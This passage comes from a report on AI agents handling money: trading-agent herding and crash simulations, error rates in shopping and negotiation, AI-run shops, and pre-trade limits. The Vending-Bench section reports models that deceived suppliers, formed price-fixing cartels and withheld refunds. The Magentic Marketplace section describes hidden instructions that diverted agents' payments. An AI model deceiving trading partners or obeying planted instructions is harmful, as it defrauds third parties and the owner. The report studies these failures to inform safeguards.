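The variance measures how far the agents' average error tends to be from zero. *N* is the number of agents, *σ*² is the variance of a single agent's error, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same.

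Ross and colleagues estimated these quantities by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios each. They counted trading as error if the gap between a share's price and its true value didn't explain it, so some of this "error" may have been sensible trading. The variance of a single model's error was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were averaged, which implies a correlation of about a half. The average error of a hundred independent agents would have a variance of about 0.0002, but with this correlation the variance would be about 0.010, nearly 50 times as much.

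More capable models behaved more alike, and whether the same company had built both models in a pair made no significant difference. If that holds generally, spreading agents across several AI companies would do less to prevent shared mistakes than one might hope. But the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

Agents that behave alike don't always do harm. When Ross and colleagues put language models in a simulated market with accurate information, the more models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the closer the price stayed to the share's true value. The result reversed when every agent read the same commentary, which wrongly claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language models, the price then strayed from the true value five to seven times as far as it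 did with random traders alone. But the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow a bad instruction.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models relied mostly on their own information and copied each other less than human subjects did. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues, because agents that ignore one another can still make the same mistake if they have similar training or read the same news.

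### The FARSIGHT experiment

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested whether AI trading agents could cause a crash by reacting in the same way, and which controls would prevent it. Their project, FARSIGHT, first rated 15 published agent designs on how well they would cope with market shocks and attacks.

The ratings were poor. None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond, and one popular design took over four minutes to reach a decision. Seven of the designs had published code, but none of that code limited losses or positions independently of the model. These were research prototypes that couldn't place real orders, so the missing limits hadn't put anyone's money at risk. Anyone who connected one to a brokerage account would have to add limits or rely on the broker's.

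Wang and Saxena then asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what they would do with 300 shares in 108 market situations. Some included an unsourced headline with bad news about the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. They differed more when only the price moved. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if the holding was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

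These answers became the rules for agents in a simulated market. The market had one stock, with a true value of $100 a share, and other traders bought when the price was below that and sold when it was above. Each agent held 300 shares, worth $30,000, and made a decision every four minutes. In most runs, the agents bought or sold with the probabilities from the earlier test, without consulting a language model. As a check, Wang and Saxena had Luna make the decisions live after the headline, and the market crashed about as often.

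The experiment used three shocks: a false headline, a large investor selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a sudden crash like the one in 2010. The table shows the deepest fall in price, on average, with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek.

| | False headline | Large seller | Sudden crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
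| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The 400 agents together held 120,000 shares, as many as the large investor sold. The investor's sales alone lowered the price by 2.6%, while the agents' reaction to the headline lowered it by 9.6%. The agents sold within about four minutes instead of ten, faster than the other traders would buy. This supports the idea that speed makes market impact worse, although only in a simulation.

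Each agent's owner lost about 5.2% of $30,000, or $1,560, after the headline. With around 100 orders a minute for four minutes, the formula gives a total loss of $624,000. None of the orders was unusually large, and a cumulative limit of $30,000 on each account would have allowed them all.

The sudden crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%, but this depended heavily on the model. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and with Luna agents it stayed at 9.2% because Luna didn't react to prices. The result for the headline was much more consistent, at about 9.6% for all three models.

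### Why the exchange pause failed and the other controls worked

US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band. In the simulation, the band extended 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and the pause began after 15 seconds at the edge. The pause never began in 300 runs with the false headline, across all three models and groups of 200 and 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell with the price and the band moved down. In the sudden crash, the pause began about twice per run and reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

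The automatic freeze reacted much sooner, blocking new orders from the agents for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually far within a minute. The position and loss limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full holding. The freeze and the limits both worked without input from the language model. Together they removed the agents' effect on the large sale and the sudden crash, and nearly all of their effect after the headline.

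The loss limit worked because agents that reached it stopped trading instead of selling their shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with an order to sell everything after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. That rule looks sensible for one investor, but hundreds of agents were following it in the same stock, so each round of selling pushed more of them past their own limits.

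Faster models didn't help either. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the sudden crash deepened to 35.9%. The freeze also sometimes stops trading for no good reason. In an hour without any shock, it halted trading among 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and among 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

### How far the simulation applies to real markets

The simulated stock was thinly traded, so selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowered its price by 2.6%. It takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run with the headline. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each of those customers would need to hold around $30,000 of the same share, which seems unlikely while many are still experimenting.

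The agents were also more alike than real ones would be. Nearly all of them saw the headline, and they all made decisions at the same interval. When the intervals varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still crashed it in 97%. When the agents had five different investing styles, 200 of them rarely caused a crash, but 400 always did. So variety raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but doesn't rule one out.

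Professional traders may not be giving agents this much freedom yet. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents lead to herding. It is also considering whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a crash. In November, Jakubowski (2026) reported a similar warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

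Data from real trading would settle much of this, but very little exists. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live markets, though economists have standard ways to measure it among human investors.

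## How often do agents make mistakes with money?

Most evidence on the error probability, *p*, comes from experiments, because companies publish very little about their agents' mistakes. Measured rates range from well under 1% to more than 10%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers counted as a mistake.

Even a low rate matters if an agent makes many transactions. If it gets each one right 99% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* transactions is

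1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each transaction, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% over 10 transactions and 63% over 100. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 transactions, the agent could make no more than about one mistake in 2,000. Rates that low are hard to confirm by testing, because even an agent that errs 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test transactions without a mistake.

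### Average success and reliability

An average success rate also doesn't show which bookings fail. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of bookings correctly. One handles every simple return flight and fails on every multi-city trip. The other fails at random on one booking in five, whatever the type. The first agent's owner can book multi-city trips personally, but the second agent's owner can't predict which booking will go wrong. If both agents attempt every booking five times, the first gets 80% of the bookings right on all five attempts, and the second only about 33% (0.8⁵).

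*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails by running each task five times. If *q* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2*q* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four of the five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

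This is one of 12 metrics, which fall under four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, each time.
- Robustness: whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which matters for deciding when to ask a person.
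- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two sets of tasks. One involved research on the open web, and the other simulated an airline's customer service desk, where the agent could issue refunds and change bookings.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains at the airline desk and barely any in web research. Even recent models often failed at a task they had completed in another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to attempt the same task.

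Agents' record with money is somewhat better than the overall score suggests. That score leaves out safety, because averaging it in would hide rare disasters. Safety improved, with the newest models breaking the airline's rules much less often than older ones. When models broke a rule, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

To score severity, another language model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run and rated every error from 0 to 10. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 counted as low severity, with a weight of 0.25. Those up to 8 counted as medium (0.5), and anything higher as high (1). The safety score is then

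1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The subtracted term has the same form as expected loss, *p* × *L*, but uses severity instead of dollars. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.3, it scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97.

Severity ratings are a poor measure of financial loss. The scale doesn't include dollar amounts, so a $20 overcharge and a $20,000 one could easily get the same rating. The worst error also counts only four times as much as the mildest, while real losses can differ by a factor of thousands. The bands are lenient too, since the scoring treated a rating of 5 as low and 7 as medium, although GPT-4o's instructions described them as medium and high. The finding that most violations were low or moderate in severity is therefore only mildly reassuring.

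The robustness tests don't cover duplicate purchases, which matter a lot for payments. Rabanser and colleagues made a fifth of the agents' tool calls fail, for example by timing out, and most models recovered well. But in the published procedure, a failed call never reaches the system behind the tool, so retrying it can't charge anyone twice.

### Buying for a customer

A shopping agent must choose between sellers as well as pay the right amount. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items plus one or two features, such as outdoor seating.

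The customer's benefit from an order was

*V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, and *F* is 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* was set at twice the usual price. If someone wants a $12 meal with outdoor seating, the right order leaves them $12 better off. The same meal at a restaurant without outdoor seating leaves them $12 worse off, since a near miss counts as worthless. That's harsh for a taco but about right for a flight on the wrong day.

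When the agents received a list of the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is that the agents hardly compared offers. All the models chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. A longer list of search results includes more unsuitable businesses, so the first offer is more likely to be bad.

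Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat, using fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. The hidden instructions often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models to the cheating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models in the test, resisted nearly all of these tricks. But in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time, so a model that resists fraud can still shop carelessly. All these models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may accept the first offer less often.

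### Negotiating a price

The clearest error rates come from Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They had nine models haggle with one another over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. The buyer's agent was told to reject any price above its budget, and the seller's agent any price below the wholesale cost. They counted a deal as a mistake if it broke either limit.

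| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The weakest models overspent most often by far, but among the stronger ones, better negotiators weren't always better at staying within budget. The best negotiator, o3, went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the rates at those budgets were higher than the averages in the table. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included budgets below the seller's cost, where the only correct choice was to refuse the deal. A one-line check comparing the price with the budget would have caught every case.

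It wouldn't have caught a poor price within the budget, which can cost more. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same position. The average payment was about $1.4 million because the products included property, so paying 2% more adds nearly $30,000. Weak sellers lost more, with GPT-3.5 getting 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 for the same goods.

More recent models seem to negotiate competently overall. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations, of which 98.9% ended in agreement. The deals captured 95.4% of the joint gains available to the two sides. But that percentage doesn't measure how the two sides split the gains, so an agent can still get its owner a bad price when the total is high.

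In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic ran a week-long test market in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without anyone approving them. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which some employees' agents used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

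The employees didn't notice, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If people can't tell when their agent has cost them 12% of the price, they won't complain, and any count of mistakes based on complaints will leave out such losses.

Anthropic didn't report an error rate. In the most obvious mistake, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had only a short interview to work from, and he would presumably have stopped the purchase if the agent had been able to ask him first.

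### Running a shop

Single deals don't show whether an agent can handle money sensibly for months. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

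The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The newer models may explain only part of the improvement. Anthropic also gave Claudius better tools, showed it what it had paid for each item and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The employees were also getting bored with haggling.

Anthropic also added a second agent as Claudius's boss, but this worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked to treat customers leniently, the boss approved about eight times as many of these requests as it denied. Anthropic says both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. This is a reason to doubt that one agent can reliably approve another's spending.

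Some mistakes had little to do with the amount of money involved. An employee proposed that the shop agree in advance on January's onion price, for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The deal was worth only $260, so a spending limit would be unlikely to have flagged it.

Hostile customers remained a problem. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), another incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports losses of over $1,000 after people in offices and newsrooms manipulated the machines. Anthropic's partner in the project, Andon Labs, has nevertheless moved on to whole shops and cafés, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). The agent in charge of its San Francisco boutique ordered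 too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and too many toilet seat covers, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, which makes it easier to compare models. In the current version, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, with unreliable deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports early-2026 scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182, a record at the time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate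 that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, so the agents still miss most of the available profit.

A higher balance doesn't mean fewer mistakes. Opus 5 invented rival bids to pressure suppliers, broke agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of that deception but still fixed prices sometimes. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model earned less than its predecessors.

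The early AI shopkeepers gave away their owner's money, and some later ones took money from other people. An owner who looks only at profit would count a withheld refund as a success, at least until the customer disputed the charge or a regulator contacted them.

### Trading contests

Profit is an even less reliable measure of mistakes in trading. In Alpha Arena, a contest in autumn 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Two made a profit and four lost money. The worst lost more than 60%.

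These are real losses, but it's hard to say how many of them came from mistakes, because a model can misread its instructions and still make money, or lose money while following them perfectly. The contest also lasted only about two weeks. A trader with an advantage of 0.1% a day, on positions that swing by 5% a day, would have to trade for about 10,000 days, (2 × 5 ÷ 0.1)², before that advantage clearly stood out from luck. A more useful contest would count the orders that broke the model's stated plan or its limits, whether or not they made money.

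### Does the error probability depend on the amount?

None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would give agents the same task many times and change only the amount. The trials with real goods also involved small sums. Half of the items in Project Deal sold for $12 or less, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records total sales of a little over $14,000 from seven vending machines.

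Zhu and colleagues came closest, because they varied the budget for each product. Buyers with more to spend bargained less. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at each product's highest budget than at its lowest. Some models paid more than the retail price when their budget was 20% above it. Typically, the seller asked what the buyer could afford, the buyer revealed its budget despite instructions not to, and the seller raised the price to match.

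This effect comes from the slack in the budget, not from the price. A $1,200 budget for a $1,000 laptop has the same 20% slack as a $1.2 million budget for a $1 million house. The effect suggests that setting a high spending limit "just in case" can make an agent spend more.

There are reasonable arguments that *p* rises with the amount. Large transactions are rarer, so developers have fewer examples to test on. Large transactions also often have more terms to get right, as with buying a house rather than cat litter. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy in web research fell on harder tasks, even though many models took far more steps on them. Large payments are also more attractive to fraudsters, who have reason to spend longer deceiving the agent.

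On the other hand, people tend to write more careful instructions when more money is at stake, and banks and sellers check large payments more closely. Larger transactions also aren't always harder. An order for $500,000 of shares has the same fields as an order for $500, and a cheap trip with three connections is harder to book than an expensive direct flight. For standard orders like these, *p* probably changes little with the amount the user intended.

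Even if an agent is equally careful with large and small purchases, a larger share of its large orders can be wrong, because some mistakes inflate the amount. Suppose an owner wants 10,000 purchases of $100 and ten of $10,000, and the agent multiplies the amount by 100 in one purchase out of every 1,000. It will send about ten $10,000 orders by mistake, alongside the ten real ones, so half of its $10,000 orders will be wrong. An order that is unusually large for its owner is therefore suspicious in itself, but a $10,000 order for someone who spends that much every day is not.

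Better checking would have to be extremely good to cancel out the effect of size. If a mistake costs a fixed percentage of the amount, it costs 100 times more on a $10,000 purchase than on a $100 one. The expected loss is 400 times larger if *p*, the chance of a mistake, doubles with each tenfold increase in the amount, and still 25 times larger if *p* halves each time. For the expected losses to be equal, an agent that errs once in 200 small purchases could err only once in 20,000 large ones, a rate of 0.005%. The lowest rate that Zhu and colleagues recorded for any model was 0.31%, for o4-mini selling below cost in deals that nobody was checking.

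## Which limits stop a mistaken transaction before it goes through?

A pre-trade limit is a check on an order's size, price or risk before the order reaches the market, and payment systems apply similar checks to purchases. The check can be a hard block, which the sender can't override, or a soft warning, which the sender can dismiss. Hard blocks matter more when an agent works alone, because an agent that has misread its instructions may dismiss a warning that would have made a person recheck the transaction.

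### Limits in code and instructions in a prompt

Suppose an owner wants an agent never to spend more than $500 at once. The owner can write this limit in the prompt, the instructions that the language model reads. Or a program between the model and the broker can reject any order above $500. The program can do this because the model only produces text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that separate software turns this text into actions and can also hold an action back.

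The instruction works only if the model understands the order it is placing, so the misunderstanding that causes a mistake can also make the instruction fail. The program's check doesn't depend on the model's understanding. Suppose a customer wants $200 of a $12 share, but the agent orders 200 shares. If the model treats the 200 as dollars, it will conclude that the order is well under $500. The program multiplies 200 by $12, gets $2,400 and rejects the order.

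Other text the model reads can also weaken an instruction. The model reads web pages and news in the same context as its owner's instructions, and some of that text may come from people who want to influence it. Wang and Saxena therefore give only partial credit to a safeguard that depends on the model following an instruction.

The broker tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* says that trading with real money requires explicit human approval, but an agent could ignore that instruction. The same page also recommends software that refuses any order without a valid confirmation code, whether or not the agent follows the instruction.

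The company that can enforce a limit also has to know about it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop's system receives a valid access token, a digital pass that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and completes the sale. Only the AI company has a record of the instruction not to buy.

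Code can enforce a limit only if someone can state it exactly. "Nothing over $500" is easy to enforce, but "a hotel near the beach" needs a maximum distance and a point to measure it from. For vaguer wishes, an instruction to the agent may be the only option, and it is still better than giving no guidance.

### Limits on amounts

A per-transaction limit rejects any amount above a ceiling. It works best against mistakes in units. If such a mistake multiplies the amount by 100, a limit of *M* stops it whenever the intended amount was above *M* ÷ 100. A $500 limit therefore catches this mistake on any purchase over $5, but a $50,000 limit catches it only on purchases over $500, so a $200 purchase could go through as $20,000.

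A useful spending limit has to be fairly close to what the owner normally spends, so it will sometimes block a purchase the owner wants. It does not stop an agent from booking the wrong hotel or the wrong weekend, or from making a purchase based on old news, because those amounts look normal.

Daily and cumulative limits deal with repeated small transactions. The total must include orders the agent has sent that haven't gone through yet. Otherwise, an agent with a $1,000 daily limit could send two $600 orders at the same time, and both would pass.

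An agent with a $1,000 cap per calendar month can spend $2,000 within minutes, half just before midnight on the last day of the month and half just after. Applying the cap to any 30-day period would prevent this.

A duplicate order can easily fit within all of these limits. To avoid duplicates, tastytrade's *Get started* recommends that software attach a unique identifier to every order. If the broker's reply never arrives, the software looks for that identifier among the existing orders before sending the order again. This check fails if the agent treats the second attempt as a new purchase and gives it a new identifier.

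### Price collars

A price collar rejects an order whose price is too far from a reference, usually the latest market price. If a share trades at $12 and the collar is 5%, the software rejects any offer to buy above $12.60. This catches misplaced decimal points and outdated quotes. It can also catch orders that are too large for the available supply, if the software estimates the price the whole order would get. Even a very loose collar would have stopped the $50.4 million cryptocurrency swap.

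Price collars miss an order for the wrong quantity when the share is traded heavily enough to absorb it. They can also miss a series of orders if the reference price moves with each one. Ten orders that each raise the price by 4% would all pass a 5% collar, but together they would raise it by 48%. A collar that also compares the price with its level an hour earlier would catch this.

Options need tighter checks because many contracts trade rarely, and the gap between buying and selling prices can be wide. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers reject agents' market orders in such contracts. According to Robinhood's *Market order for options*, the broker may similarly block any customer's order if few of the contracts are outstanding.

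### A computed maximum loss

A limit on size can miss most of the danger in an options trade, because leaving out one part of the trade can raise the possible loss enormously. A better check calculates the worst possible loss before the order goes out.

The largest possible loss is simple to calculate if all the options expire on the same day. Between one strike price and the next, the profit or loss changes in a straight line as the share price changes. The software therefore only has to check the profit or loss at a share price of zero and at each strike, and then check whether the line slopes downward above the highest strike. If it does, the loss has no limit.

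The table shows this for the earlier bull put spread, in which an investor sells a put with a $100 strike, buys one with a $95 strike and keeps $100 in premiums. In the last column, the agent has left out the protective $95 put.

| Share price at expiry | Result with the protective put | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |

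A $500 limit on maximum loss would allow the complete spread and reject the incomplete one. A limit of ten contracts would allow both, since each sells only one put contract.

The two halves of a spread may not execute together. If the agent sells the $100 put but the purchase of the other put fails, the investor is temporarily exposed to the full loss on the $100 put, which can reach $9,900. Wang and Saxena suggest also calculating the loss on each half separately. Applied strictly, this check would reject the spread above because of that possible $9,900 loss. It seems better to send both halves as one order that executes completely or not at all, as one of the agents they studied does.

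Checking the maximum loss adds little for ordinary shares, where a buyer can lose no more than the amount paid. The check also doesn't detect a spread on the wrong company. Unless the software adds up the possible losses, it can also miss that 20 spreads that could each lose $400 could together lose $8,000.

### Permitted products and payees

An owner or broker can also list what an agent may buy and whom it may pay, and have software reject everything else. If the list contains only large US companies, the agent can't buy an obscure cryptocurrency by mistake. A list of approved payees would have stopped the agent Lobstar Wilde from sending its tokens to a stranger, but it would also have blocked most of what the agent did, which was give money to strangers.

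Allowlists can't catch a wrong choice between two permitted options. An agent could use an approved booking site to reserve a hotel in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon, or buy a ticket for the wrong weekend from an approved airline.

Brokers already limit which products each customer can trade. According to Robinhood's *Placing an options trade*, Level 2 customers can buy options and sell calls on shares they own, and Level 3 adds spreads with limited risk. Under US rules, brokers base a customer's level on their experience and finances. Wang and Saxena object that this information doesn't describe the software that will place the orders, and they want brokers to give each agent its own level. They calculate that barring agents from uncovered options would remove the risk of unlimited loss from six of the eight broker interfaces they studied.

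### Dedicated accounts with capped funds

The simplest way to cap a loss is to limit how much money the agent can access. The limit applies to any kind of mistake, including ones nobody anticipated. But it doesn't prevent mistakes, so the agent can still lose all of that money.

The cap holds only if the account can't borrow, sell short or draw money automatically from the owner's main account. The balance can also grow, as Lobstar Wilde's did when strangers sent it tokens, so an owner who wants to keep the cap the same has to move the excess out.

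Cards can work the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that Robinhood gives a shopping agent a virtual card with its own number, which the customer can delete at any time. Fortune describes the monthly spending cap as optional, while The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card features* reports that customers set a spending limit before the agent becomes active.

### Previews

A preview, or dry run, shows what an order would do without sending it. The broker's system returns the cost, the fees and any problems, such as a lack of funds. If an agent mistakenly prepares a $2,400 order instead of a $200 one, the preview shows the $2,400 cost. The agent could still send the order, so a preview is only a warning unless a person or a program checks the result.

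Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating an order and placing it. Simulating an order returns warnings, but Wang and Saxena found that an agent can skip this step.

tastytrade's *MCP Server* describes a stricter design. The agent must preview an order to get a token, a code that it can use once within 60 seconds. The token is tied to a hash, a short string computed from the order's details, and changing any detail changes the hash. An agent therefore can't preview one share and then order a thousand.

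But the agent can request the token and use it without involving anyone else. If it wrongly believes it should buy a thousand shares, it will preview and then order a thousand. As Wang and Saxena point out, the token shows only that the agent's two steps were consistent. So tastytrade's statement that any action placing an order requires a separate confirmation doesn't necessarily mean that a person confirms it. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken also requires an acknowledgement before its riskier tools will run, but the owner can turn this requirement off with one setting.

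### Signed mandates and the Agent Payments Protocol

These controls are all poor at catching a mistake like a flight booked for the wrong weekend. The seller or payment company can catch that automatically only if it knows what the user asked for.

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 as a common format for this information. It records the user's permission in a mandate, a cryptographically signed statement. The user's device signs the mandate with a secret key, and other companies check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the agent alters the mandate after it is signed.

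In the version Google launched, the mandate depends on whether the user is there at the moment of purchase:

- User present: the agent puts together a cart, and the shop signs it to guarantee the items and price. The user then signs a cart mandate for exactly those items at that total.
- User absent: the user signs an intent mandate beforehand, setting conditions for a later purchase. It can name permitted shops and particular products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry time. It also describes the request in ordinary language.

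In both cases, the card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The bank can then treat a purchase as riskier if the user was absent.

A cart mandate is very good at stopping an agent from changing the price or the item after the user has agreed. But it doesn't help if the cart already contains a booking for the wrong weekend and the user signs without noticing.

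An intent mandate can catch more mistakes without the user's attention, but only where its conditions are precise. If the mandate lists the permitted shops, simple code can reject any other shop. But if "the second weekend in May" appears only in the ordinary-language description, a language model has to interpret it, so that condition has the same weakness as an instruction in a prompt.

To reduce this problem, Fortune describes a method in which the AI company translates the request into limits that other systems can enforce, and the user approves and signs them before the agent starts. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes but not to buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. Shops and payment companies would have to check these limits before each action. A mistaken translation could still get through, and the user's signature might count against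 them in a dispute.

Gong calls the general approach "bounded autonomy" and argues that agents become more useful as the range of actions people can safely delegate to them grows. On this view, a good mandate lets a user delegate a purchase they would otherwise have made themselves.

### The limits that options-trading agents have

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena published the most detailed count so far of the limits that trading agents have. They searched 765 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 215 that let a language model make or propose options trades. Nearly all 215 were created in 2026, and 60% appeared around a single hackathon.

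One study scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. The sample included every broker interface, academic system and reasonably popular open-source project found in the search, plus nine smaller projects chosen for their variety of designs. A safeguard earned full marks only if it worked outside the model and the agent couldn't switch it off.

| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Have an outside pre-trade limit | Can trade with no mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss |
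|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Popular open-source projects | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Smaller open-source projects | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 10 | 17 | 13 |

Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 10 have a pre-trade limit outside the model. This overstates how common such limits are, because six of the 10 are smaller projects that Wang and Saxena picked by hand. Four of the 15 broker interfaces and popular projects, which most customers would use, have such a limit.

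The definition of a limit was also broad enough to include a rule that a person must approve every order. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation seem to have met it with such a rule, which leaves tastytrade as the only one of the eight brokers with a numerical limit that counted.

Only four of the 22 calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before the trade. Two are the interfaces of the brokers Robinhood and Alpaca, and the other two are small projects with almost no users. Each of these projects had eight safeguards outside the model, while no broker interface had more than three.

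Of the 17 systems that can trade without a mandatory human step, 10 have no check between the agent's decision and the order. The other seven have a confirmation step, but it is off by default, a setting can turn it off, or the agent can complete it alone. Only three of the 26 systems always require a person to approve each order.

Thirteen systems can reach unbounded loss because their agents can sell uncovered options. Four of them had an outside limit of some kind. Human approval doesn't remove the danger, because a person may approve the sale of an uncovered option without realising that a protective part is missing.

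The code for Webull's interface contains controls on the value and quantity of orders, but the part that checks options orders never uses them, so they don't stop a mistaken options order. Knight Capital had the same problem with its $2 million limit.

None of the 26 systems checked whether its news came from a genuine source or compared its market data with a second supplier. Most of their limits can therefore stop an order that the account can't afford, but not an affordable order based on false information.

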